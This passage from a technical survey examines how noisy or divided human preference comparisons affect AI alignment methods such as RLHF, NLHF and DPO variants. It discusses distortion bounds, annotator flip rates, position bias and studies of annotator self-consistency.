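Gölz and colleagues use an example to show how much loss is unavoidable. Take β = 5 and a large number of answers. About 20% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 80% get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. The minority's strong preference for the special answer and the majority's weak preference against it cancel, so every comparison is an even split and any rule can only guess which answer is special. With so many answers, it will almost always guess wrong. The special answer provides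 an average utility of about 0.20 and every other answer about 0.08, so a wrong guess loses a factor of about 2.5. Making the majority's utility smaller brings the loss up to the maximal lottery's factor of 2.53.

Therefore, when each user supplies a single comparison, no rule has a better worst case than the maximal lottery. With two or more comparisons per user, a rule might do better by using the fact that the same people keep picking the special answer. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to every rule that gives little probability to an answer that loses to all the others. Most rules that voting theorists favor meet this condition.

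The ratio depends on where zero is on the utility scale. If every answer were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, even the worst choice would achieve at least half of the best average utility, and a guarantee of 39% would be useless. The bound also understates performance for populations that mostly agree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a version that depends on how much average utility people lose by sharing one answer instead of each getting their favourite. If that loss is 0.05 and β is 5, the maximal lottery falls short of the best shared answer by at most about 0.08.

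### The comparison with reward models

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does worse with the same pooled comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on how far the trained model may drift from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the maximal lottery's, or about 6.4 when β is 5. For large β, it is at least about β, twice the maximal lottery's distortion.

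The gap between NLHF and RLHF widens when the trained policy must stay close to the starting model. NLHF keeps the same distortion factor compared with the best policy that stays equally close. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β, and it can be unbounded if the developer selects the pairs for comparison in a correlated way. In one example with three answers, nearly all the comparisons include the same answer. The scores fit those comparisons well but rank the other two answers in the wrong order. If the starting model almost never produces the frequently compared answer, training has to choose between those two.

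This result is less damaging to RLHF than it first appeared. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential growth comes from the mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and those that the starting model produces. When annotators compare answers drawn from the starting model, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has distortion proportional to β, as NLHF does, though possibly with a larger constant. So a developer has less reason to switch to NLHF for the sake of average utility if the comparisons use the starting model's own outputs than if they use answers from elsewhere.

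### Guarantees for groups

The bound for NLHF compares average utility over the whole population. Even when that average is high, a group with unusual tastes may get very little utility and do far worse than the bound's factor implies.

Brodkey and colleagues extend the bound to groups the developer names in advance, such as people over 50 or people with children. If the groups don't overlap, the developer can compute a maximal lottery for each. If they do overlap, a parent over 50 belongs to two groups but receives one answer, so their algorithm keeps a separate lottery for each group and serves each user a blend of their groups' lotteries. After a user makes a comparison, the algorithm updates the lotteries of all the groups that include that user. In the limit, every group gets the same distortion factor as the whole population does under NLHF, measured against the best single lottery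 for that group. Each user needs to supply only one comparison, and the data required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

The experiment used ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,369 people rated four coffees. The ratings served as utilities, and the learning algorithms received only one simulated comparison per person. With six overlapping groups, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for NLHF. An untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12, so NLHF did worse for that group than no training.

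In that experiment the simulated people always picked the coffee they had rated higher, so β was infinite and the theory gave no guarantee. When Brodkey and colleagues repeated it with a β of 4, the figures were 1.09 and 1.27. The theoretical factor at that value is 2.07, which suggests that results for ordinary populations are much better than the worst case. In a parallel experiment, a language model playing various personas rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. The new method did slightly better with a β of 4 (1.06) than with perfectly consistent choices (1.07), so less noise does not always improve results.

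Both experiments generated the comparisons from the logistic formula or from the ratings themselves, so they show what happens if people choose this way but don't test whether people do.

### Noise that shrinks as the stakes grow

The reply holds only if noise is tied to utility, meaning that people choose more reliably when they have more at stake.

The proof doesn't depend on the exact shape of the logistic curve, because it uses only the two straight lines. Suppose there are positive constants k and K such that, whenever a person's utilities for two answers differ by d, their margin in favour of the better one is between k·d and K·d. The same steps then show that the distortion is at most K/k. People and pairs of answers can therefore vary a good deal. For example, if everyone's choices are logistic but β varies from 1 to 5, the distortion is at most 2.5/tanh(0.5), or about 5.4.

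The condition fails, for example, if noise does not depend on utility. If everyone has a flip rate of 0.1 on every pair, a utility gap of 0.01 produces a margin of 0.8, just as a gap of 1 does, so no moderate K will work. The pooled margins are then the share margins multiplied by 0.8. Because everyone's vote has the same size, all the voting guarantees hold again for people's settled preferences, but the limit on lost utility no longer holds. In the example of the 51 and the 49, the lottery would return the majority's answer and deliver about a hundredth of the possible average utility.

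The opposite failure occurs when people can't see a difference that matters to them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from ones that are "hard because hidden". An answer may be fluent but subtly misleading, or a plan may look helpful but create risks much later. An annotator with limited time will choose between such a response and a sound one almost at random, even though the gap in utility is large. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are the utility gap multiplied by an attention factor that varies from pair to pair, plus a default tendency, such as a liking for confident prose. When attention is close to zero, so is k, and the bound is useless. A slight default tendency toward the misleading answer is then enough to make it the Condorcet winner, even if everyone would reject it after reading carefully.

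Varying attention doesn't always hurt the maximal lottery. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, which everyone values in that order. Annotators notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other differences, so B's large wins over C make a reward model rank B above A. But the majority still chooses the better answer in every pair, so A is the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery returns it. The lottery gets this right because the annotators agree and have no default tendencies. When people disagree, uneven attention changes how much each person's vote counts, as in the 60/40 example.

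There is little evidence about which of these descriptions fits real annotators. The prison inmates' choices between rectangles are a reason for caution, because the inmates noticed the same difference in area much more often in one pair than in another. Xing also found cyclic patterns in the log-odds of human votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (now LMArena). These patterns exceed sampling noise, and giving each model a single score could not produce them. Uneven attention would explain them, but so would a mixture of users with different tastes whose individual choices each follow a logistic curve exactly, because an average of logistic curves is generally not logistic.

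Xing proves that for any set of utilities, some combination of attention factors and default tendencies reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Pooled comparisons, however many, therefore cannot show whether annotators notice what matters to them. A developer who relies on the distortion bound is assuming that they do.

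## How within-annotator noise produces near-ties

Annotators misread answers, lose patience and click the wrong button. Suppose that everyone has a settled preference between a and b, that a share s of people prefer a, and that everyone has the same flip rate ε, below 1/2. Then a wins a comparison if someone who prefers a reports it correctly or someone who prefers b makes a mistake:

P(a≻b) = s(1 − ε) + (1 − s)ε.

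In terms of margins, this is

observed margin = (1 − 2ε) × true margin.

At ε = 0.45 the factor is 0.1, so a unanimous preference for *a* looks like a split of 55 to 45, as in case (C), and a real split of 60 to 40 looks like 51 to 49.

Because this noise shrinks all the margins by the same factor, it would not change the maximal lottery if a developer knew the observed margins exactly. NLHF as developers usually run it is an exception, because it penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. Dividing all the margins by ten has the same effect on the trained policy as making that penalty ten times as strong, so noisy annotators leave the model closer to where it started.

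### How many comparisons a near-tie needs

Developers estimate margins from samples. With n comparisons of a near-tied pair, the sampling error is about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 comparisons. That equals the true margin when everyone prefers a, as the table assumes, and the flip rate is 0.45.

| Flip rate | Expected share for a | Chance that b leads after 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed to cut that chance to 2.5% |
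|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | under 0.01% | 20 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.7% | 92 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 13.5% | 380 |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 38% | 9,600 |

At a flip rate of 0.45, the answer that nobody prefers leads in roughly one sample in seven. The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so halving the margin 1 − 2ε quadruples it. Noise also narrows the margin when people really disagree. A 60 to 40 split takes about 92 comparisons to detect if nobody makes mistakes and about 9,600 if everyone has a flip rate of 0.45.

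Near-ties are a practical problem for leaderboards. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), separating two models on Chatbot Arena takes thousands of judgments when their margin is at most 0.1. The vote counts do not show how much of that closeness comes from noise.

### A cycle in nobody's preferences

Suppose everyone ranks three answers in the order a, b, c, and a flip rate of 0.45 reduces every margin to 0.10. A developer collects 100 comparisons of each pair. In this sample, a beats b and b beats c by the expected 55 to 45, but c beats a by 51 to 49 because a gets six fewer votes than expected. The sample margins are +0.10 for a over b, +0.10 for b over c, and −0.02 for a over c.

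These margins form a cycle, and the formula for cycles gives a, b and c weights in the ratio 0.10 : 0.02 : 0.10, so the lottery picks a 45% of the time, b 9% and c 45%. Everyone ranks c last, but it gets nearly half the probability because it is the only answer that beats a in the sample.

With 100 comparisons per pair, about one sample in ten contains a cycle. Most of these cycles run in the direction just described and give c about 40% of the probability on average. In another 13% of samples, there is no cycle, but b or c beats both other answers and gets all the probability.

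The developer could easily miss the damage, because the 45/9/45 lottery wins about 47% of fresh comparisons against a. But the lottery returns b or c on 55% of draws, and everyone would have preferred a each time. The inequality that Khalaf and colleagues use to limit the loss from wrong margins still holds here, but it limits the loss measured in noisy clicks. Measured in settled preferences, the loss is ten times as large, because a flip rate of 0.45 divides every margin by ten.

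The more answers there are, the less often the top one beats all the others. If everyone agrees on a ranking of ten answers, with the same flip rate and 100 comparisons per pair, the top answer does so in only about 16% of samples.

So far we have assumed the same noise for every pair, even though a and c are further apart in everyone's ranking than a and b. People may make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. *PORT* (2026) proposes a training method for noisy labels and tests it both with labels flipped at a fixed rate of 0.4 and with labels whose probability of being flipped depends on the gap in reward between the two answers.

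The second kind produces fewer false cycles. In the logistic model, the utility gap between a and c is the sum of the gaps between a and b and between b and c. If a beats b and b beats c with probability 0.55 each, a beats c with probability 0.60, and the chance that c leads after 100 comparisons falls from 13.5% to under 2%. Cycles of any kind then appear in about 3% of samples, and those that favour c in only about 1%. Errors in comparing a with c are the most likely to put the worst answer on top, but people get that comparison right most often. Near-ties between neighbours in the ranking remain, but confusing two neighbours does people less harm.

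### When some pairs are harder than others

Flip rates that differ between pairs but stay below 1/2 shrink the margins unevenly, as a network's estimates do when some pairs have little data. A Condorcet winner remains one, but the weights in a cycle can change even with unlimited data. In Brandt's five-voter cycle, b beats c by 0.6, the other two margins are 0.2, and a has probability 3/5 in the maximal lottery. Suppose b and c are long, technical answers that people compare with a flip rate of 1/3, while they make no mistakes on the other pairs. The margin of b over c then falls to 0.2, and the lottery gives each answer probability 1/3. The probability of a falls although nobody's preferences have changed and nobody made a mistake in a comparison involving a.

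### When some people are noisier than others

Flip rates that differ between people can do more damage, because they can erase a majority altogether. Suppose 60% of people prefer a and have a flip rate of 0.30, and the other 40% prefer b and have a flip rate of 0.20. Then

P(a≻b) = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50.

The pair looks exactly tied because votes are weighted by consistency. Each supporter of a contributes 0.4 of a vote on average and each supporter of b contributes 0.6, which cancels the difference in how many supporters each has. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the estimate only gets closer to 0.50. In any real sample, one of the two answers will probably be slightly ahead by chance, and the maximal lottery will then return that answer every time.

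The smaller the majority, the smaller the difference in error rates needed to erase it. A 55% majority disappears if its members make mistakes about 9% of the time and the minority never does.

### Random clicks

An annotator who clicks at random gets half of those comparisons wrong, so clicking at random 20% of the time is equivalent to a flip rate of 0.10. A flip rate of 0.45 is equivalent to clicking at random 90% of the time, which is extreme for a paid annotator on an easy pair but less so for two long answers that take ten minutes to check.

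*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a commitment level, which is 1 for someone who answers as carefully as standard reward modelling assumes. In one version, the level acts as a temperature in the Bradley–Terry model, so less committed people choose more randomly. The paper proposes mixing in check questions with known answers and rewarding annotators for getting them right. This should make annotators more careful on average, but it works best for gross carelessness. Check questions need clear answers, so someone can pass all of them and still choose almost at random between two good responses.

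### Position bias

People sometimes click on the first answer without reading. Suppose everyone does this on 20% of comparisons, and 40% of people prefer a. If a is always first, its share is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52, so it wins even though most people prefer the other answer. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise. Half of the careless clicks then go to each answer, and a's share is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.42. The margin shrinks from the true −0.20 to −0.16, just as if everyone had a flip rate of 0.10.

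Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, prove a related result for training reward models. They let the annotators' error rate depend on whether the first or second answer is really better. In one of their examples, the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators never err on those but err half the time on the rest. Randomly swapping the order of the recorded answers leaves the training loss unchanged and produces a single error rate of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

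For a maximal lottery, the order in which a pair appears on the screen has to vary between annotators. Swapping the order in the records after people have answered averages the error rate over the whole dataset, but it doesn't correct the margin of any pair that every annotator saw in the same order.

Human annotators seem to have only a mild position bias. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The paper suggests that the later response may leave a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The latter would be a real difference in quality, and the annotators' separate helpfulness ratings favoured the second response by a similar amount. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation of language models, a random 10% of comparisons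 were repeated with the options swapped, and people's answers were consistent more than 90% of the time on average.

Language models used as judges can be much more biased. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, the models kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average when the two options swapped slots. They chose the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%.

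*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how this bias can vary from pair to pair. It reanalyses an experiment in which older language models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions, with each pair shown in both orders. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, about 20 points less often than it chose other models' descriptions over human ones. This apparent distaste for its own writing came from position bias, which decided 72% of the items with its own descriptions and only 26% of the others. Among items on which the judge chose the same text in both orders, it chose its own descriptions 2 points more often than other models'. Showing both orders had pulled one share much closer to 0.5 than the rest, and this kind of uneven shrinkage moves the weights in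 a cycle.

### Asking the same person again

One remedy is to show each person the same pair several times and keep the answer they give most often. With three showings, that answer is wrong 21.6% of the time for someone with a flip rate of 0.30 and 10.4% of the time for someone with a flip rate of 0.20. In the example of the vanished majority, this moves P(a≻b) from 0.500 to 0.512, which restores only a narrow majority for a.

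If everyone has the same preference and the same flip rate, asking each person more than once wastes money. At a flip rate of 0.45, about 380 single answers from different people cut the risk of picking the wrong winner to 2.5%. If each person instead answers three times and only their majority answer counts, reaching the same risk takes about 500 answers in total.

Repeated questions are more useful for measuring flip rates. In the true-and-error model, someone with flip rate ε gives two different answers to a repeated question with probability d = 2ε(1 − ε), so 1 − 2ε = √(1 − 2d). The developer can then divide each person's votes by 1 − 2ε. In the example, the supporters of a give different answers 42% of the time, so each of their votes gets a weight of 2.5. The supporters of b do so 32% of the time and get a weight of 1.67. Each person then contributes one full vote on average, and the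 margin returns to its true value of 0.2.

This correction gives the most weight to the least reliable people, which makes the estimate noisy. Even with known flip rates, reducing the risk of picking the wrong winner to 2.5% would take about 460 comparisons, compared with 92 if nobody made mistakes. The flip rates are also hard to measure. After 20 repeated pairs, the estimate of a 42% disagreement rate has a standard error of 11 points, so the developer could not tell that annotator from someone who answers at random. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

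Many datasets have no repeated labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how reliable ordinary chatbot users are by generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. It assumes that an attentive user will favour the stronger model's responses more often than a careless one does. But an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style would look careless.

### Letting people declare a tie

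In case (D), ten people in 100 prefer a and the rest do not care. The coin-flip corollary of Maura-Rivero and colleagues means that forcing a choice does not change the expected margin, but forcing a choice does add a lot of sampling error. In samples of 100 comparisons, b leads 13.5% of the time when choices are forced, but can never lead when there is a tie option, because nobody then votes for b.

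The option helps less in case (C), where everyone prefers a but often reports b, because people who have misread an answer do not know that they should be unsure.

Wang and colleagues forced annotators to choose by leaving out the option of calling two responses equally good. They wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of staying neutral. This partly worked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. But the average preference rounded to zero in 22% of all tasks, and Wang and colleagues dropped these from the training data as too uncertain. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues, however, that if people do perceive ties, a reward model trained on forced choices will misjudge how strong their preferences are.

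A developer who allows ties must decide how to count them. Khalaf and colleagues' formula divides by wins plus losses and leaves out ties, so ten votes for a and 90 ties would give a margin of 1. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives 0.1. The choice can change the lottery's weights in a cycle, because tie rates vary between pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports that the median tie rate on Chatbot Arena was 11.4% over all well-sampled pairs of models and 21.1% over those with margins of at most 0.1. Dropping ties therefore tends to inflate small margins more than large ones.

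A tie also doesn't always mean that two answers are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that draws in such votes depend more on how difficult and subjective the question is than on how close the two models' ratings are. Rating systems predicted votes 1% to 3% better, in relative terms, when their updates ignored draws.

### Training methods that correct for noise

Several training methods estimate which labels are wrong. Most modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one.

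The simplest corrections assume a single flip rate and undo its effect on average. They don't change an unpenalized maximal lottery, and a margin with the wrong sign in the sample keeps the wrong sign. A correction can change the lottery only if it treats some people or pairs differently from others.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this for people. Their method, originally called Latent Collective Preference Optimization, assumes that every pair has one "noise-free preference" and that annotator k reports it with probability η_k, which is 1 minus that annotator's flip rate. Training alternates between two steps:

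1. For each label, compute the probability w that it is correct. If the model being trained gives the labelled preference probability p, then w = pη/(pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
2. Train the model on the label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w, and set each annotator's η to the average w of their labels.

Suppose the model gives a label probability p = 0.2. If the label comes from an annotator with η = 0.9, w is 0.69 and the model trains mainly on the label as given. If η = 0.6, w is 0.27 and the model trains mainly on the reversed label.

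Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, whose training data has 227 annotators. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 41.1% of length-adjusted comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, up from 36.7% with ordinary DPO. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. On another dataset, which lacked annotator identities, the method treated all labels as coming from one person and raised the Mistral model's rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. Other settings of two tuning parameters gave gains of only 1.6 to 4.9 points. The benchmark's judge is a language model, so the results are evidence of better answers by that judge's standards, but they don't show that the trained models represent the annotators' preferences more accurately.

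Cao and colleagues also prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model already matches the true preference distribution. This condition is hard to meet because the developer is still trying to learn those preferences. For a single pair, a share of 0.55 fits a unanimous preference with η = 0.55 and a 55 to 45 split with η = 1 equally well. But in experiments with artificial noise, the estimates tracked the true reliabilities closely.

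*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) corrects for label noise in each pair instead. Its flipping-aware DPO assumes that people first choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the label then flips with a probability ε that depends on the pair. A small logistic model predicts ε from the lengths of the responses, how unlikely their wording is under the language model, and the gap between their implied rewards. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no influence on training, and above 0.5 training can push toward the opposite of the label.

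With 40% of labels flipped, a small model trained this way on the UltraFeedback dataset picked the better response in 70.8% of test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO. On a second dataset the figures were 98.8% and 58.6%. But the simulation favours the method, because Xu and colleagues flipped a label whenever a formula based on features of the pair passed a threshold, so the same kinds of pairs were always wrong. Their correction used the lengths of the responses, so it could look for this pattern. A distracted person's flips would be much harder to predict. With no artificial flips, accuracy on UltraFeedback was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for ordinary DPO, but the trained model's answers beat the starting model's about equally often under both methods (66.9% and 67.0%).

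### When the "noise" is disagreement

These corrections work well when people agree but make mistakes. However, they exaggerate the majority when people really disagree. Suppose people are split 60 to 40 in favor of a and nobody makes mistakes. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 0.3 would divide the margin of 0.2 by 0.4 and conclude that 75% of people prefer a. A developer who assumes a rate of 0.4 would conclude that everyone does.

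With two answers, this may not change the maximal lottery, which returns answer a in either case. In a cycle, this pushes the margins toward 1 and the lottery toward equal weights, as majority labels from large panels do.

Some methods openly treat minority preferences as noise. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on training image generators, sets out to determine which label is "more consistent with general public" and to correct the negative influence of minority preferences. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) are more careful, writing that their "latent true preference" is a statistical summary and is not meant to impose a single correct answer. They estimate a table of error rates for each annotator, including how often the annotator declares a tie when there is a true preference, and they give less weight to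 pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. A 3 to 2 vote therefore counts for less than a 5 to 0 vote, though never for less than half of the maximum weight. But each pair still gets only one label, and training omits the losing one.

Weighting people by reliability also makes it harder to recover a majority that noise has hidden. In the example with flip rates of 0.30 and 0.20, a's supporters needed more weight per vote, but reliability weighting gives them less. If the developer weights each vote by how accurately the person reports their own preference, 0.7 for a's supporters and 0.8 for b's, a's share falls from 50% to 48%, and b wins.

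A group can lose influence even on questions where it is part of the majority. Suppose 40% of annotators often disagree with the rest, and the method halves their weight. On a new pair, all of them and a quarter of the others prefer c to d. That is 55% of annotators but 44% of the weighted vote, so d wins.

Cao et al. and Huang et al. measure an annotator's reliability by how well their labels match the model's predictions or other people's labels. An annotator who has unusual tastes but would give the same answers every time can therefore score as badly as one who clicks at random.

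## How to tell disagreement between people from inconsistency within them

A developer has to compare an annotator's repeated judgments of the same pair to tell whether that person has unusual tastes or clicks at random. Most preference datasets don't allow this because each person judges a given pair only once.

### One answer per person

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 people at random from a large population and asks each person once whether a or b is better. If 55% of the population firmly prefers a, each answer has a 55% chance of being a. The same is true if everyone picks a 55% of the time. The answers are independent in both cases, so any set of 1,000 answers is equally likely under both explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that a better estimator would not help, because anonymous choices between two options carry no information about which explanation is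 correct.

Having several people judge each pair doesn't separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within them if each person answers only once. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Some of those annotators might have answered differently a week later.

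### What a second answer adds

Now suppose each person judges the pair twice. Person i picks a with probability p_i each time, and the two answers are independent given p_i. They match if both are a or both are b, which happens with probability 1 − 2p_i(1 − p_i). Let A be the average of this match rate over people. As before, P is the average of p_i. The variance of p_i across people is then

Var(p_i) = P(1 − P) − (1 − A)/2.

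The first term is the total variation in a single answer from a random person. The second is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), the part that comes from people's own inconsistency. Whatever remains is disagreement between people. For the sources of P = 0.55 described at the start, the results are:

| Source of the 0.55 | Match rate A | Variance of p_i | Share of variation that lies between people |
|---|---|---|---|
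| Firm 55 to 45 split | 100% | 0.2475 | 100% |
| Everyone picks a 55% of the time | 50.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Everyone prefers a but errs 45% of the time | 50.5% | 0 | 0% |
| Ten people firmly prefer a, ninety answer at random | 55% | 0.0225 | 9% |

Two different people agree with probability 1 − 2P(1 − P), which is 50.5% in every row. The variance is half the gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. Developers can average this gap over many pairs of answers, which is useful when each pair has only a few repeats.

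A few dozen repeats are enough to recognize a split between people with firm preferences. Telling a match rate of 55% from one of 50.5% would take about 1,000 people answering twice.

Two answers per person reveal only the variance of p_i, which can be the same in different populations. If half the people pick a 70% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time, P is 0.55 and A is 55%, just as with ten people who always pick a and ninety who choose at random. But half the people in the first population usually choose b, while nobody in the second does. Ten answers per person would distinguish the two populations, because about ten out of 100 people in the second would pick a every time, compared with one or two in the first.

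### Mistakes, memory and time

The second and third rows of the table are identical apart from their labels. No number of repeats can separate a weak preference from a strong one that people report badly. A tie option can help because it lets people report a weak preference, but it does little about misreading. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* shows that repeats and an option to abstain each distinguish between populations that look the same in two-way answers, and that both together distinguish more than either alone. The paper does not claim that everyone who abstains finds the answers incomparable, or that every lasting disagreement reflects a difference in values.

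The formula also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given p_i, so A is too high if people remember their first answer and repeat it. Suppose everyone chooses a with probability 55% but copies their earlier answer on half of the repeats. A then rises from 50.5% to about 75%, and the formula attributes half of the variation to disagreement between people, even though everyone has the same p_i.

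Waiting longer reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds for good reasons. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants who acted on a chatbot's responses frequently revised their ratings of those responses afterward, especially for accuracy and relevance. If someone follows bad advice between the two ratings, a mismatch in their answers reflects what they learned rather than noise.

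*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences. They may have forgotten what they chose, or not cared much about the choice.

### Repeated labels in language tasks

The most careful evidence on annotators' self-consistency comes from tasks in which people label texts instead of comparing AI answers. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers do four such tasks twice, two weeks apart. The workers changed their label in about 25% of cases. Each task had 50 texts, and 16 of the 30 people who began the study finished both rounds of all four tasks.

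| Task | Possible labels | Match with own earlier label | Match with another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| What is its sentiment? | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% |

People agreed with themselves only slightly more often than with each other. According to the variance formula, differences between people account for a little under a fifth of the variation in the two tasks with two labels, and inconsistency within people accounts for the rest. A few careless workers cannot explain this inconsistency, since individual match rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%.

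Abercrombie and colleagues also sorted the texts by how consistently each person labelled them and how much people agreed with each other. If settled differences of opinion caused most of the disagreement, many texts should have high agreement within people and low agreement between them. Only 14.5% did, while 36.5% were low on both. However, experts' labels for the contested texts (subjective, ambiguous or straightforward) did not predict which pattern a text would show.

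If everyone had the same flip rate on every two-way item, a 25% mismatch rate would imply a flip rate of about 0.15, by the earlier formula for repeated questions. Margins would shrink to 71% of their true size, so a developer would need twice as many comparisons to detect them.

This conversion is only illustrative. The formula doesn't apply to two of the tasks, which had three labels. Abercrombie and colleagues picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the texts were probably harder than average, and classifying a text is a different task from choosing between two answers. Flip rates also vary from text to text. A 25% mismatch rate would also arise if people made no mistakes on half the texts and guessed at random on the other half. The margins would then be unchanged on the first half and zero on the second, where no amount of extra data would recover them.

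There is some evidence that inconsistency varies in this way. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied 404 people who answered the same moral scenarios in at least three sessions. Their answers were less stable on scenarios they found difficult, and modestly less stable on those they thought about for longer. The paper concludes that the instability is not just random noise. The pattern is a good argument against a single flip rate, but it doesn't rule out random choice, because someone who is nearly indifferent would also find the decision hard, take longer over it and choose less consistently.

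Few studies measure whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a database of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did. Two of those tested different intervals between labelings, and both found that consistency fell as the interval grew.

### Repeated comparisons of AI answers

There is very little direct evidence that separates disagreement between people from inconsistency within them in pairwise judgments of AI answers. In November 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* noted that nobody had examined whether judges change over time and would later give a different verdict on the same comparison.

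*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. Only one of the answers drew on personal memories. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

Under the uniform flip model, 68% agreement corresponds to a flip rate of 0.20, which would shrink margins to 60% of their true size. With so few comparisons, the flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.31, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people. People may also have reversed themselves less often than the 68% suggests, because the scale included "about the same" and moving to that option on the second occasion apparently counted as a mismatch.

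People who had called one answer "much better" favoured it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". We would expect this difference if people choose more reliably when they care more, as the bound on lost average utility requires. But with only 46 "much better" comparisons and 29 "slightly better" ones, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers responded by using only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model. That makes the labels more reliable but discards information about the pairs on which people were closest to indifferent.

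The study cannot show how much of the variation comes from differences between people. Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so no two people judged the same pair.

Other evidence is even thinner or less direct. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, one annotator tried weeks later to predict the pairwise choices they had made in a single conversation, and got 60% right. *DRACULA* (2026) had 18 people choose again which actions they wanted an AI research assistant to take. Their new selections predicted their old ones about as well as GPT-5 did from their history (F1 scores of 0.672 and 0.664, where 1 is perfect). One user first wanted the report to open with definitions of fall detection because these suited the intended audience. The second time, the user rejected the definitions because they already knew what a fall was. Both choices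 make sense, and a developer who recorded the report's intended reader each time would see no inconsistency.

People can be much more consistent than this. In *PriorProof* (2026), raters compared 12 pairs of mathematical proofs three times each. Three raters agreed with their own majority verdict in 35, 35 and 33 of the 36 showings, when guessing would average 27. But the study excluded a fourth rater, who spent a median of about seven seconds on material meant to take at least 90. The researchers devised their consistency measure after seeing the results and then made it the official criterion for exclusion, so the high scores partly reflect the screening.

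### Ratings of similar prompts

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing datasets for cases where the same person had rated very similar items differently. PRISM contains scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. They counted a gap of at least 15 points on a scale of about 100 as inconsistent. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

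Neither figure cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had the same replies. The rate is 55% in an appendix that includes far more PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included. The PluriHarms ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of these pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one of the two prompts about cruelty to a cat asks for more graphic detail. On the three pairs that make the same request in different words, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

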